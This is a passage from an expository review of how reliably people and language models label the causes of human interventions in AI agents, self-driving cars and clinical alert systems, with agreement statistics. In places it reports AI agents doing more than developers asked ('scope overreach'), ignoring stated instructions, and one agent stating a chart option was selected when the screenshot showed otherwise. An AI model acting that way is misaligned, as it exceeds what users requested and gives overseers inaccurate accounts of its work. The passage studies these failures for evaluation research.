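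The annotators also preferred different types. Annotator A spread flags fairly evenly across the types, B mostly chose "reflect", and C chose "clarify" for 13 of 15 flags. Alpha was 0.226 for "reflect" and −0.106 for "clarify". Modgil treats "pause" as uninformative because C never used it, and concludes that the annotators show no agreement on type.

That conclusion is somewhat too strong. Modgil calculated the alphas over all 56 actions, so when one annotator marked "clarify" and another saw no need to intervene, that counted as disagreement about type. The published disagreement rates imply that both annotators chose "reflect" for three of the six actions that two people flagged, and that no two annotators chose "clarify" for the same action. Six actions are too few to say much, but in these data the annotators disagreed mainly about where to intervene.

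Modgil also discarded one annotator's full set of labels. That annotator had marked 53 of the 56 actions as "clarify", apparently thinking that the task was to describe each step. Modgil clarified the brief, stressed that flags should be rare, and had the annotator start over. Discarding the first set was reasonable because it was made for a different task. But one of the three annotators therefore had extra guidance, and the reported agreement includes that person's second attempt. Krippendorff's standard, as Artstein and Poesio summarize it, is stricter. It requires that the instructions be fixed before labeling begins and that annotators work independently. Modgil met the second condition, since no annotator saw the others' labels.

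The study's original aim was to compare automatic methods of deciding when to interrupt an agent. Modgil scored them against one annotator's labels with F1, a measure that penalizes both missed flags and false alarms. Language models that judged every action scored at most 0.222 in the final runs, and the result was unstable. One setup had scored 0.545 in an earlier run and got 0.222 when Modgil repeated it. For two sets of flags, F1 is the same number as the agreement on flagged actions, so B would score 0.43 against A, and C would score 0.26. The comparison is loose, because Modgil scored each type of intervention separately. Still, a low score against one person's labels says little about a method if other people score low too. (Modgil later corrected the explanation for why another method, based on a model of the agent's frustration, kept raising alarms. The correction doesn't affect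 the annotators' results.)

The evidence is thin because it comes from one run of one agent, three annotators and a single author. Agreement could have been much higher on a run with one obvious blunder. Modgil acknowledges that the data can show that the judgment is subjective, but not how subjective it is in general.

### Measuring "whether" and "why" separately

In a log of real interventions, the location of each event is already known, but annotators still have to decide whether it was a correction or a routine takeover before they label its cause. A single agreement coefficient for both decisions can be misleading.

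Suppose two reviewers label 100 takeovers and agree on which 60 were routine and which 40 were corrections. The codebook lists two causes for corrections, "sensor fault" and "planning fault", but the reviewers can't tell them apart. Each picks one at random, so they agree on the cause of 20 corrections and disagree on the other 20. Across all three labels, the reviewers agree on 80 takeovers and kappa is 0.64. Separate calculations give a kappa of 1 for whether a takeover was a correction and 0 for its cause. The combined kappa looks acceptable only because the reviewers can recognize a routine takeover.

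*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) reports two agreement scores for a related task. Three computer-science students read 156 short scenarios in which an AI agent is about to do something for a user, such as deleting a file, and decided whether the agent should act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Alpha was 0.543 for whether the agent should go ahead at all and 0.437 for the choice among all four responses. Pochampally therefore uses the labels mainly to judge whether a model should act.

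The 0.437 figure still includes disagreements about whether to act. It is also a poor measure of agreement on the rarer reasons for stopping, since most of the majority labels were "act" (69) or "ask for permission" (71), with only 8 for a missing fact and 1 for refusal. Agreement on "why" is easier to interpret when it is measured only on items where the annotators agree that someone should step in, but few items may remain. For A and B in Modgil's study, there would be three.

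If the calculation treats "cannot determine" as a missing label, an event with only one remaining label drops out of alpha, because there is nothing to compare that label with. Alpha then describes only the events that at least two annotators found clear enough to label. Counting "cannot determine" as a category avoids this and shows whether annotators agree about which recordings lack the evidence to identify a cause.

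### Several labels for one event

The usual formulas assume one label per item, but Modgil's annotators could give an action more than one type, and annotator A gave 11 labels to 8 actions. One solution, which Modgil used, is to treat each possible label as a separate yes-or-no question and calculate a coefficient for each. Krippendorff's alpha evaluates one variable at a time anyway.

The alternative is to treat all the labels a reviewer gives a clip as one answer and decide how much any two such sets differ. For example, two reviewers label ten driving clips, and both write "cut-in" for four and "sharp curve" for another four. For the last two, one reviewer writes both labels and the other writes only "cut-in". Alpha is 0.67 if any difference counts as a full disagreement, and 0.81 if sharing one of the two labels counts as half a disagreement.

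Two defensible choices of distance between labels can give different agreement values for the same reviewers. Artstein and Poesio warn that this flexibility makes the values hard to interpret. Anyone who uses a distance should choose it before seeing the labels and report the stricter figure as well.

Asking about each cause separately shows where the reviewers disagree on the same ten clips. They agree perfectly on which clips contain a cut-in, but alpha is 0.62 for sharp curves, so the codebook's definition of a sharp curve needs fixing.

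### How uncertain is a coefficient from a small sample?

With so few flags, a single decision has a large effect on kappa. If B had overlooked one of the three actions that both annotators flagged, their kappa would have been 0.22 instead of 0.35.

The variance formulas in Gwet's paper give a 95% confidence interval for A and B's kappa of about 0.00 to 0.70, so the data are compatible with both no agreement beyond chance and quite good agreement. The interval for AC1 is about 0.68 to 0.95. AC1 is more stable partly because it depends so little on the flagged actions. Narrowing the interval for kappa to 0.1 on either side of the estimate would take around 700 actions at the same rate of flagging.

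Even the wide interval is probably too narrow. When Gwet simulated raters labeling 60 items, 95% of which belonged to one category, the true variance of kappa was about one and a half times the formula's estimate. The formula also assumes a random sample of items, but the actions in Modgil's study are consecutive steps of one run, and an agent that is stuck at one step is often still stuck at the next.

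Labeling more actions would not show how much agreement depends on the choice of annotators. The interval describes only A and B, and replacing B with C lowers kappa from 0.349 to 0.092. An interval for alpha, usually calculated by repeatedly resampling the labeled items with replacement, also keeps the annotators fixed. To learn how well other people would agree, a study needs more annotators, preferably people who did not help write the codebook.

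### Where the thresholds come from

Many studies describe their agreement using a scale from *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977). Below 0 is "poor", up to 0.20 is "slight", up to 0.40 is "fair", up to 0.60 is "moderate", up to 0.80 is "substantial", and anything higher is "almost perfect". Landis and Koch introduced these labels to discuss one example, where two neurologists diagnosed multiple sclerosis from the same patient records, and called the divisions "clearly arbitrary". On this scale, the agreement between A and B is "fair" by kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1.

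The stricter cut-offs of 0.667 and 0.8 come from Krippendorff's work on content analysis, a method of drawing conclusions from texts by sorting their contents into categories. Reidsma and Carletta trace the 0.8 in *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (2008) to a comment in Krippendorff's 1980 textbook that correlations between two hand-labeled variables tended to be insignificant when the reliability of the labels was below 0.8. Values between 0.67 and 0.8 allowed tentative conclusions. An influential 1996 article by Carletta brought the rule into computational linguistics, where people also applied it to kappa.

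Artstein and Poesio note that Krippendorff later called even 0.8 "a pretty low standard", and they describe deciding what counts as adequate agreement as "little more than a black art". Modgil uses 0.667 as the benchmark, and an alpha of 0.047 would fail any standard. The choice of benchmark matters more for a result like 0.7, which would be "substantial" on one scale and barely usable on the other.

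A threshold also doesn't distinguish between kinds of disagreement. In simulations, Reidsma and Carletta trained a program on labels with deliberate errors. When the errors were random, it could learn well even from labels with low kappa. When the simulated annotators overused one label, the program learned to overuse it too, and its test scores overstated its accuracy because the test labels had the same flaw. If the pattern to be learned was weak, this could happen even with a kappa above 0.8. C's 13 "clarify" flags, compared with 2 each from A and B, may be such overuse. A coefficient alone would not reveal it, but counting how often each annotator used each label does.

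## How often do annotators agree on causes?

The most direct evidence comes from Tang and colleagues' study of coding agents. Two researchers independently labeled 100 episodes in which a developer had pushed back against an agent, and they chose the same cause in 65% of them. Tang and colleagues drew these episodes from the 16,118 they found in 20,574 sessions. An episode counts only if the developer objected or made a correction in the conversation, which excludes failures that someone noticed only later.

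### Seven causes of developer pushback

Tang and colleagues built their codebook in three rounds. Two researchers first read 100 episodes separately and wrote their own categories, then merged the results. The language model GPT-5.4 applied the draft to every episode, and people reviewed ten episodes per category to decide which categories to split, merge or redefine. The second round clarified four categories. The third merged "inconsistent instruction", which covered only 0.11% of episodes, into "underspecified instruction". The researchers then saw no need for further changes.

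The final list has seven causes. The shares come from the model's labels for all 16,118 episodes:

- Underspecified instruction (15.36%): the developer's request was vague, incomplete or inconsistent.
- Scope overreach (9.47%): the agent did more than the developer had asked.
- Premature action (11.11%): the agent acted before it had gathered enough information about the project.
- Context loss (4.30%): the agent's work conflicted with something established earlier in the conversation.
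- Default-driven override (2.44%): the agent followed its usual practice instead of a preference the developer had stated.
- Instruction-following failure (36.49%): the agent did not follow a clear instruction, and none of the causes above explains why.
- Cannot determine (26.85%): the log does not show the cause.

The shares add up to more than 100% because 6% of episodes have two causes.

The largest category of causes is a residual class for episodes that the more specific causes don't explain. It describes what the agent did but gives little information about why. The most common form of breakdown is the violation of an explicit constraint, and 73.68% of those episodes have "instruction-following failure" as their cause. These two labels are nearly equivalent, since the first means that the agent broke a rule the developer had stated and the second means that it failed to follow a clear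 instruction.

The model marked 94.18% of these attributions as directly supported by the log, although the log directly shows only the instruction and the agent's failure to follow it, not what made the agent fail. Together, this class and "cannot determine" cover 63.34% of the episodes, so for most of the dataset the cause label doesn't identify a mechanism that an engineer could fix.

### Agreement on what happened and on why

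The two researchers answered six questions about the episodes. Tang and colleagues counted only exact matches as agreement, so two people who shared only one of two labels were counted as disagreeing. The researchers then settled their differences by discussion, and the last column shows how often the model's label matched the one they agreed on.

| Question | Two researchers | Model and settled label |
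|---|---|---|
| Does the conversation show a resolution? | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Who resolved the problem? | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| What form did the breakdown take? | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| What did it damage? | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| How severe was the damage? | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Why did it happen? | 0.65 | 0.72 |

(The rows on who resolved the problem and what it damaged apply only to some episodes, and rest on samples of 34 and 29.)

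An annotator can usually see in the conversation whether the developer and the agent fixed the problem. Identifying the form of a breakdown takes more interpretation, because the annotator has to compare the request with the result. To identify the cause, the annotator has to infer what happened inside the agent or in the project files, and the log contains little of either.

Tang and colleagues reported percent agreement because kappa can be low when one label dominates. That concern is fair for resolution, where about nine in ten episodes have the same answer, but it applies less to causes, where the largest class has just over a third of the episodes. If the researchers used the labels about as often as the model did, kappa would be roughly 0.55 for the cause, 0.75 for the form of the breakdown, and between 0.5 and 0.7 for resolution, depending on how many of the 100 episodes they considered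 resolved. So much of the high agreement on resolution is due to chance, but even after correcting for chance, agreement is higher on the form of the breakdown than on its cause.

Disagreements about what went wrong could lead to disagreements about the cause, but they can explain at most part of that gap. The researchers agreed on the form in 79 of the 100 episodes and on the cause in 65, so in at least 14 episodes they agreed on what had gone wrong but gave different causes.

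Two of the published examples show how annotators could disagree on a cause. In one, a developer asked why a slide was showing in landscape format, and the agent changed the format of the presentation. The developer had wanted landscape all along. The intervention is labeled "scope overreach" because the developer had only asked a question. But an annotator could also defend "underspecified instruction", since a question like that is often a polite request for a change.

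In the other example, a developer asked an agent to deploy some code, and the agent joined two commands with a symbol that the Windows shell PowerShell did not accept. The label is "default-driven override". According to the codebook, this cause requires a preference the developer had stated, but in the quoted exchange the developer hadn't mentioned the shell before the error. "Premature action" seems to fit better, because the agent could have checked which shell it was using.

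The table gives no reason to think that the model labels causes better than either researcher. The model's 0.72 is its agreement with the settled labels, while the 0.65 is the researchers' agreement with each other. If the researchers settled every disagreement by adopting one of the two original labels, they matched the settled labels about 82% of the time on average. This comparison favors the researchers, because they helped decide those labels.

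Models also disagree with each other about causes. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 agreed on 60% of the causes when they labeled the same episodes. Tang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 label 500 episodes a second time, with a separate prompt for each question instead of one prompt for all of them. Only 61% of its cause labels stayed the same, compared with 95% of its resolution labels. The logs were identical both times, so many of the cause labels seem to depend on how the question is asked.

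### Agreement on whether anything went wrong

People agreed much more on whether an episode was genuine. Two annotators checked 200 episodes from the final dataset and disagreed about only 6. But those episodes had already passed an automated filter, which had a lot to remove. Tang and colleagues describe two kinds of error in the records the model first extracted.

The researchers call one kind of error normative prior bias. The model reported a breakdown because the agent had departed from the model's own idea of good behavior, such as by acting without asking first, even though the developer had shown no sign of minding. They call the other kind the observational blind spot. The model blamed the agent for something outside the log, most often by reporting that the agent had never done what it promised. Many coding tools record file edits and commands outside the chat, so their absence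 from the chat doesn't show that the agent skipped them.

Of the records the filter rejected, 42.28% had the first kind of error and 57.72% had the second. Claims about missing agent actions alone made up 35.68%. When Tang and colleagues deleted the filter's written definitions of these errors and kept only the general criterion, the share of records that passed rose from 56.2% to 74.0%. They read 30 of the extra records and found 27 were false.

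A person reviewing driving clips could make two mistakes. They might call a takeover unnecessary because they would have let the car keep driving, which judges the driver by the reviewer's own standard. They might also conclude that the driver overlooked a hazard because the clip shows no early reaction, even though the clip may not have captured one.

### Low agreement when categories overlap

*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) found much lower agreement on reasons for intervening, although its annotators had all the text they needed. The interventions in this study are a language model's comments in a written conversation among several people, not human overrides. The model writes out its reasoning before deciding whether to speak. The annotators read this reasoning and chose which of five reasons for speaking it gave: correcting a fact, defining a concept, providing data, identifying a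 source, or synthesizing or reframing the discussion. They could also answer that there was no clear type.

Two people labeled the same 120 texts without seeing each other's answers. They chose the same label for 46 of them, which gives a kappa of 0.21. Leaving out the texts that either person marked as having no clear type raises kappa only to 0.23.

Much of the disagreement seems to come from categories that overlap. In 31 of the 74 disagreements, one annotator chose "providing data" and the other chose a closely related label. That label was "synthesizing or reframing" in 13 texts and either "correcting a fact" or "defining a concept" in the other 18. For example, an assistant that tells a group its deadline is Friday, not Thursday, is both providing data and correcting a fact. The annotators also had different habits, since one chose "synthesizing or reframing" for 36 texts and the other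 for 16.

Mendi and Bent also had another language model, GPT-5, label the same texts, and it agreed with each annotator more than the two annotators agreed with each other. Its kappa was 0.42 with one and 0.53 with the other. The published counts imply that both annotators chose a different label from GPT-5 in only 5 of the 120 texts. This could mean that GPT-5 was usually right and that the annotators made separate mistakes. Mendi and Bent instead conclude that people can't apply these five categories reliably, and that small differences in their own results, which depend on the labels, are within the noise. The numbers fit either explanation, because nobody had established which reason each text really gave. Either way, a company that hired one of these annotators would get substantially different reasons than if it had hired the other.

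### High agreement when the task defines the answer

At the other extreme, Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) report kappas of 0.90 to 0.97 in *Human Interventions as Labels*. They gave an agent one-line requests and a workspace with three items. For example, a user asks the agent to ship the draft addressed to Sam. The agent should ship it if there is exactly one such draft, and ask which one the user means if there are two. The failure under study was asking when the request was already clear, which most of the models did on more than 80% of the clear requests.

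In the study by Zavattari and colleagues, a program rather than a person issued the interventions. The program has a record of which item each request refers to, so it can determine whether a question was necessary. The researchers compared its judgments with those of two people on 60 episodes. Kappa was 0.933 and 0.900 between the program and each person, and 0.967 between the two people.

These figures have weaknesses. The first annotator was the lead author, and the episode names on the screen contained a code for the correct answer, though the annotator reports not having noticed it. The second annotator saw neutral names but pressed the wrong key three times. Before the researchers corrected those entries, one of this annotator's kappas was 0.791. With only 60 episodes, the three errors lowered it noticeably.

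More importantly, the kappas only measure agreement on whether to intervene. The second annotator and the program agreed on the type of failure in 28 of the 30 episodes where both would have intervened. That is also high, but it isn't corrected for chance agreement, and one type of failure dominated the study. If most of the 30 episodes were needless questions, the annotator could have matched the program nearly as often by always choosing that label.

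### Why the results differ so much

The Pisa task leaves almost no room for interpretation. The request and the three items are all the information there is, so the overseer can't act on a cue that is missing from the record. The annotator only has to check how many items fit the request. Agreement is high because the rule is clear and the record is complete, so the result doesn't show how well annotators would do on the case of the child at the kerb.

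In *Why2Speak*, the record was also complete, but several labels fitted the same text and no fact could show which was right. The results for the coding sessions lie in between. Their categories are better separated and include an option for unclear causes, but the logs leave out much of what the agent did.

Some of the difference also arises because the Pisa kappas measure agreement on whether to intervene, while the *Why2Speak* kappas measure agreement on the reason. Pochampally's annotators, who answered both questions about the same scenarios, likewise agreed more on whether the agent should go ahead than on which of the four responses was right. But agreement on whether to intervene can also be low, as it was among Modgil's three annotators.

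Pochampally's annotators also rated how confident they were. One gave the top rating of 5 to 155 of the 156 scenarios, while another averaged 3.30. The confident annotator agreed with the other two on 68.59% and 64.74% of the four-way labels, only slightly more often than those two agreed with each other (63.46%).

### Finding the root cause of an agent's failure

In several studies, annotators label the root cause of a failed run by an AI agent. Nobody intervened in these runs, so the labels describe failures, not interventions. They are still a useful comparison because annotators have to search a record in the same way to find the root cause of an intervention. One of the best-known lists of failure types, MAST by Cemri and colleagues, has 14 entries. According to Tang and colleagues, it is based on 1,642 runs of multi-agent systems. They add that this kind of research uses benchmark tasks,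 where the goal is set beforehand and no developer is present to change their mind.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) measured agreement on such runs. Three people with at least a year of experience building these systems identified the agent mainly responsible for each failure and the step where the failure began. Before they discussed their answers, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. Finding the step is harder, partly because there are many more steps than agents, but knowing the step is more useful to an engineer who wants to prevent the failure.

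Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report higher agreement in *CUADebug*, which studied agents that operate a desktop computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. Six trained researchers labeled 204 failed runs, with two researchers per run. Before discussion, the two chose the same step in 85.8% of runs, the same one of five broad categories in 94.6%, and the same one of 30 subtypes in 85.8%. Chance explains little of the agreement on steps and subtypes, since there are so many to choose from.

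One reason for the high agreement is that the researchers had a rule for where to stop. They worked backward from the failed result to the earliest step that introduced a new mistake, ignoring steps that only inherited an earlier one. In one run, the agent had to draw a line chart but produced a chart with points and no lines. At step 21, the agent had stated that the option with lines was selected, while the screenshot showed the option without lines highlighted. Both annotators chose this step and labeled it a misreading of the screen. The record contained the screenshots and the agent's reasoning, and the task made clear what the chart should look like.

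Another reason may be that the annotators could see a cause proposed by a program while they worked. If both accepted the same proposal, they would agree even where they would have chosen differently on their own. They probably didn't accept most proposals, since the programs matched the human subtype in at most 36.8% of cases when the researchers tested them on 144 of the runs, assuming the proposals shown to annotators were of similar quality. But a proposal could still lead both annotators to the same answer in a close case. A better test would hide the proposals from one annotator in each pair.

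Programs are still far behind people on this task. In 2025, Shaokun Zhang and colleagues collected failure logs from 127 systems of cooperating agents, had experts label them, and tested automated methods against the experts' labels. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to evaluating and operating such agents, the best method for naming the responsible agent was right in 53.5% of cases but found the decisive step in only 14.2%. Some methods did worse than random guessing. The guide concludes that a complete log of a failure doesn't establish its cause, since the same log may support several explanations.

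*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) goes further and argues that a failed run can have several correct causes. An agent can often reach a goal in more than one way, and people with different ideas of the right strategy will see the run go wrong at different steps. The paper therefore proposes a set of plausible steps, each with a reason, instead of one answer. This is convincing for failures of strategy but less so for the chart, where the screenshot contradicts what the agent wrote. A low agreement coefficient therefore doesn't show whether the annotators made mistakes or all gave defensible answers, and someone has to read the disagreements to find out.

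All of these figures also depend on the annotators having the same list of causes. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested what happens without one. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro go through the failed runs in four different random orders, adding, splitting and merging its own causes as it went. Only one of the four attempts covered all 144 runs, and it ended with 40 subtypes and the number still rising. Another model compared the four lists and found no subtype with the same name in any two of them. When the subtypes were translated into the human list, each attempt had recovered between 15% and 28% of the human subtypes. People might diverge less, but the result suggests that much of the agreement on causes comes from the shared list.

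### Hospital records

Medical researchers have studied the same kind of judgment for much longer. Reviewers read a patient's record after the fact and decide whether the care caused harm and whether the harm was preventable. Like an outside reviewer of an intervention, they have only what the record contains.

In *Is detection of adverse events affected by record review methodology?* (2013), Unbeck, Schildmeijer and colleagues had two teams review the same 350 admissions to the orthopedic department of a Swedish hospital. Each team had a nurse and two physicians. The nurse screened every record and passed on those with a possible adverse event, meaning unintended harm caused by care rather than by the illness. The physicians then rated on a six-point scale how likely it was that care had caused the harm. One team's nurse read the whole record with 18 broad criteria in mind, while the other's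 looked for 53 mostly narrow warning signs, read only the relevant parts, and had at most 20 minutes per record.

Within each team, the two physicians agreed very well on the possible events that both had reviewed. They agreed on whether care was the cause in 93% of 30 events in the first team and 88% of 43 in the second. For whether the harm was preventable, the figures were 100% and 95%. (These are raw percentages. The first team judged 87% of its events preventable, so two physicians who guessed at that rate would agree about 77% of the time.)

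But the first team found 151 adverse events in the 350 records, and the second found only 99. The physicians' high agreement did not reflect this gap because it covered only events that the nurse had already passed on. The researchers then showed each team the events that only the other had found. The second team accepted 38 of the 43 it was shown, and the totals rose to 155 and 137. So the teams mostly agreed about an event once both had looked at it. Unbeck and colleagues suggest that the difference came from the methods, how seriously the teams took minor harm, and local knowledge, since the first team had members who knew the department's specialty and record system.

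The same can happen with an intervention log. If a company measures agreement only on takeovers that one reviewer has already marked as corrections, it will get a figure like the 93% and won't learn how many corrections that reviewer missed.

Judging whether a death was avoidable is harder. Bion, Aldridge and colleagues (2017), in *Two-epoch cross-sectional case record review protocol comparing quality of care*, cite an earlier review of 3,400 hospital records in which avoidable deaths made up 3.6%. Adjusting for inconsistency between reviewers lowered the figure to below 1%. When avoidable deaths are this rare, misjudging a small share of the other records can produce more false cases than true ones, so most deaths that a single reviewer calls avoidable may not be.

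To plan a review of 4,000 emergency admissions in England, Bion and colleagues had to estimate how consistent their reviewers would be. Based on earlier work, they assumed that only 30% of the variation in the ratings would reflect real differences between the records, even after removing the effects of strict or lenient reviewers and of individual hospitals. That is much less encouraging than the agreement within the Swedish teams, although both the measures and the reviewers were different. The Swedish physicians had practiced on the same 11 records and discussed their assessments before they started, while the English study would use 80 doctors recruited from many hospitals. Bion and colleagues expected the large number of reviewers to keep unusually strict or lenient ones from distorting the averages their study needed, but it would not make the judgment on any single record more reliable.

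## Who should assign the label: the overseer, an outside reviewer or a model?

Most of the annotators in the studies above inferred someone else's reasons from a record. The person who intervened can often say more. For example, the safety driver behind the van knew about the child, who isn't visible in the clip. But overseers forget, and they can be sincerely wrong about why they acted. There may also be too many interventions to ask about, which is the main argument for having a language model do the labeling.

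### What only the overseer knows

Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, asked overseers to explain themselves. Their dataset, CowCorpus, contains 400 runs in which 20 people used an AI agent to do things on websites. The agent proposed each action, and the person could let it continue, pause it or take over. Everyone did the same ten standard tasks, such as comparing the mileage of two used cars, and ten tasks of their own choosing. From the participants' annotations after each task and their answers to open questions, Guo and colleagues identified three motives for intervening:

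- Correcting an error, for example when the agent clicked the wrong thing or got stuck in a loop.
- Enforcing a preference that the agent's action didn't match.
- Helping with a difficult website, or taking control to prevent a mistake.

An outside reviewer would have missed some of these reasons. Participants said they often hadn't specified a preference, such as a brand of toothpaste, until they saw the agent going against it. A reviewer reading the log of that run would see an agent about to buy toothpaste, as instructed, and a person stopping it, and could reasonably conclude that the intervention was unnecessary.

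People also stopped the agent in advance because it had failed at the same task before. Participants had up to three tries at each task and chose one run to submit, and the dataset keeps only that run. So the reason for a takeover may lie in an earlier run that is missing from the data.

Guo and colleagues report no agreement figure for the motives, so we don't know whether two researchers would have sorted the participants' explanations the same way, or whether a reviewer with only the recording would have identified the same motive as the participant. They also don't say how often each motive occurred. The step-by-step labels in the dataset show when a person intervened but not why. The number of human actions is unclear, because the paper gives a total of 1,476 but its averages per run imply about 500.

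The motives also overlap. An agent that ignores a stated price limit counts as violating a preference, though it has also made an error. CowCorpus is therefore good evidence that overseers have reasons that can't be seen in a log, but not of how common those reasons are.

### Can people report their own reasons?

An overseer may give the wrong reason for their own intervention. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviews psychology experiments in which people often failed to identify what had influenced them. In one, participants wrote essays against their own opinions and then moved toward the position they had argued for. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behavior by judging what would plausibly cause such behavior, rather than by remembering what happened in their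 minds. Their explanations are right when the real cause happens to be both noticeable and plausible.

A child near the road is easy to notice and a plausible reason to brake, so the safety driver's explanation is probably correct. But suppose the driver braked because a slight wobble in the van made them uneasy, though they didn't notice the wobble itself. Asked for a reason, the driver might say that the gap was closing, because that is a common reason to brake. The reviewer who chose "following too closely" would then agree with the driver because they share an idea of why people brake, and both would be wrong.

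Psychologists have disputed how far Nisbett and Wilson's evidence supports their conclusion. Ericsson and Simon (1980) argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* that people can reliably report what they were paying attention to, especially while they are doing the task or just after it. Their reports become inaccurate when they are asked about something they never paid attention to, because they have to infer the answer.

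This suggests asking a driver "What did you see just before you braked?", which they may remember, rather than "Why did you brake?", which invites a theory. It is also better to ask about one event than to ask "Why do you usually take over?", because the driver would have to summarize many events from a selective memory. A detailed answer is stronger evidence that the person remembers. Ericsson and Simon give the example of someone who says they used subgoals to solve a problem. That is weak evidence, because they could say it without remembering anything. If they describe particular subgoals that fit the rest of the evidence, the answer is much harder to explain without a real memory. Similarly, a driver who says "a child in a red coat, by the second parked car" has given the company something to check.

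Ericsson and Simon also note that mental processes become automatic with repetition and leave less to report. So a safety driver with years of practice might be better than a trainee at intervening but worse at explaining why they intervened. Guo and colleagues similarly suggest that interventions are often intuitive. They infer this from the fact that language models predicted the timing of interventions less accurately when told to reason first, which is weak evidence about how people decide.

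### Asking later, and replaying the recording

In driving-simulator experiments, psychologists at the University of Nottingham (2019) found that on up to 15% of occasions, drivers could not recall an approaching vehicle seconds after looking at it. They were about five times more likely to forget a motorcycle than a car. These vehicles had not made the drivers intervene, though, and people may well remember the cause of an intervention better.

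Drivers forget most of their near-accidents within a couple of weeks. They are more likely to remember the serious ones and those they consider their own fault. A company that asks about a month of takeovers at once will probably get memories of the dramatic ones and guesses about the rest. The same problem occurs outside driving. *Ecological Momentary Assessment and Alcohol Use Disorder Treatment*, a review, compares reports that people gave during daily life with what they recalled later, including about relapses. It describes discrepancies of varying size in every type of study.

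Under California's monthly reporting, a failure on the first day of a month can be about six weeks old when the report is due. A company that interviews its driver only while preparing the report may therefore get little more than the driver's inference about the cause.

In prompted or stimulated recall, the overseer watches a recording of the intervention and says what they were thinking at the time. The replay can bring back an event they would otherwise have forgotten, and it makes clear which event the question is about. But the overseer may also use the clip to come up with a new explanation. A month later, the safety driver would see the van and the shrinking gap, but no child. A driver who had forgotten the child might sincerely say, "I was getting too close." The driver would then be labeling the clip as an outside reviewer does, but the company may trust the answer more because it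 came from the driver.

The company can reduce the risk that the driver infers a cause from the replay instead of remembering it by asking for the driver's account both before and after the replay, and keeping both. If the replay leads the driver to mention something it doesn't show, such as a child on the right, the detail probably comes from memory, although the driver could still be mistaken. If the driver mentions only what is on the screen, the company can't tell whether the driver is remembering or inferring. I know of no figures on how accurate prompted recall is for interventions in automated systems, so how long a delay it can make up for is an open question.

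### Asking for a reason on the spot

An overseer who tags the cause during or just after the intervention avoids the delay of labeling it later, but is busy at that moment and may choose whichever tag is quickest to enter.

Hospitals have the most experience with overseers labeling their own interventions. When a clinician orders a drug, software may warn about an allergy, a dose or an interaction with another drug. The clinician can override the warning, and the software often prompts them for a reason. The roles differ slightly from those in a self-driving car because the software interrupts the person first, but the clinician is still overruling an automated system, and the stated reason serves as a cause label.

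*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers about 4.2 million overrides in two Saudi hospitals. Clinicians gave no reason for 37.7% of them. For another 43.3%, they chose "physician approved override", which records who made the decision but not why. So at least 81% of the overrides have no usable reason. Clinicians typed their own explanation in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and 68% of those entries were nonsense, such as a single letter.

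A better list of reasons helps to some extent. In *Increased appropriateness of customized alert acknowledgement reasons for overridden medication alerts*, Dekarske, Zimmerman and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned 22 clinicians to start with either a standard list or one tailored to the type of warning, then switched them to the other. Over 1,829 warnings, clinicians more often chose a reason that fitted the type of warning when they had the tailored list, but the frequency of nonsensical answers did not change significantly. A tailored list probably helps clinicians who are trying to answer and does little about those who just want to close the window. The researchers also tested only whether a reason matched the type of warning, not whether it was what the clinician had in mind, so a fitting reason could still be false.

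A driver who has just braked for a child can't safely use a menu, but could say "child, right side" into a microphone, as Hans and Adamy's trainees spoke while driving. People who supervise coding agents often type their reason anyway, because they have to tell the agent what to do next. Some stop the agent and type nothing, which makes the cause harder to label, and a single optional question at that moment would get a reason from some of them.

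### Checking the chosen reason against the record

Hospitals also allow a direct comparison between overseers and outside reviewers, because a patient's chart may show whether the clinician's reason was true. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) made this comparison for 36 primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. Clinicians had to choose a reason when they overrode a software warning that two drugs could interact and seriously harm the patient. Slight and colleagues randomly selected eight overrides from each of the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates, for a total of 496. After an initial screening, a pharmacist looked in 338 charts for evidence that matched the chosen reason.

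| Reason the clinician chose | Overrides checked | Evidence the reviewer looked for | Evidence found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will monitor as recommended | 121 | The right test, ordered in time | 43 (35.5%) |
| Will adjust dose as recommended | 35 | An adjusted dose, or monitoring if the warning gave no dose | 21 (60.0%) |
| Patient has already tolerated combination | 78 | Five half-lives of the newer drug had passed | 63 (80.8%) |
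| Other, with no explanation | 80 | Any possible reason in the notes | 70 (87.5%) |

The 35.5% figure mainly reflects whether clinicians followed through on "will monitor", and is weak evidence of whether they chose that reason honestly. A clinician can intend to monitor and then forget, or the patient can have the test at another hospital whose records the reviewer can't see.

"Already tolerated" is the closest equivalent to a driver naming a trigger, because it is a claim about something the clinician could have known at the time. The charts supported it in about four out of five cases. Slight and colleagues suspect that some clinicians picked this or another reason just to get on with the order. The same could happen at a car company if "planned stop" were the easiest option to select.

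In the last row, by contrast, clinicians who left "other" blank seem to have had a reason in most cases, and in 47 of the 80 the patient had already been prescribed both drugs. The decisions behind the missing labels may therefore have been good. But a reviewer who searches a long chart for "any possible reason" will usually find one, and nobody asked the clinicians whether it was their reason.

The value of a label may also depend on who chose it. Medical assistants carried out the action implied by their reason for overriding a warning in 33 of 34 cases, while staff physicians did so in 67 of 143. This doesn't prove that physicians were more careless, because the two groups may have chosen different reasons or prescribed different drugs. All these figures come from clinicians who overrode unusually many warnings, so others might do better.

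The reviewers weren't fully independent of the clinicians' labels either. The initial screening removed 97 of the 218 overrides with the reason "will monitor". It removed none with "already tolerated" or a blank "other", because the study's rules sent those straight to the chart review. The clinician's choice of reason therefore affected whether the researchers could judge an override inappropriate during screening.

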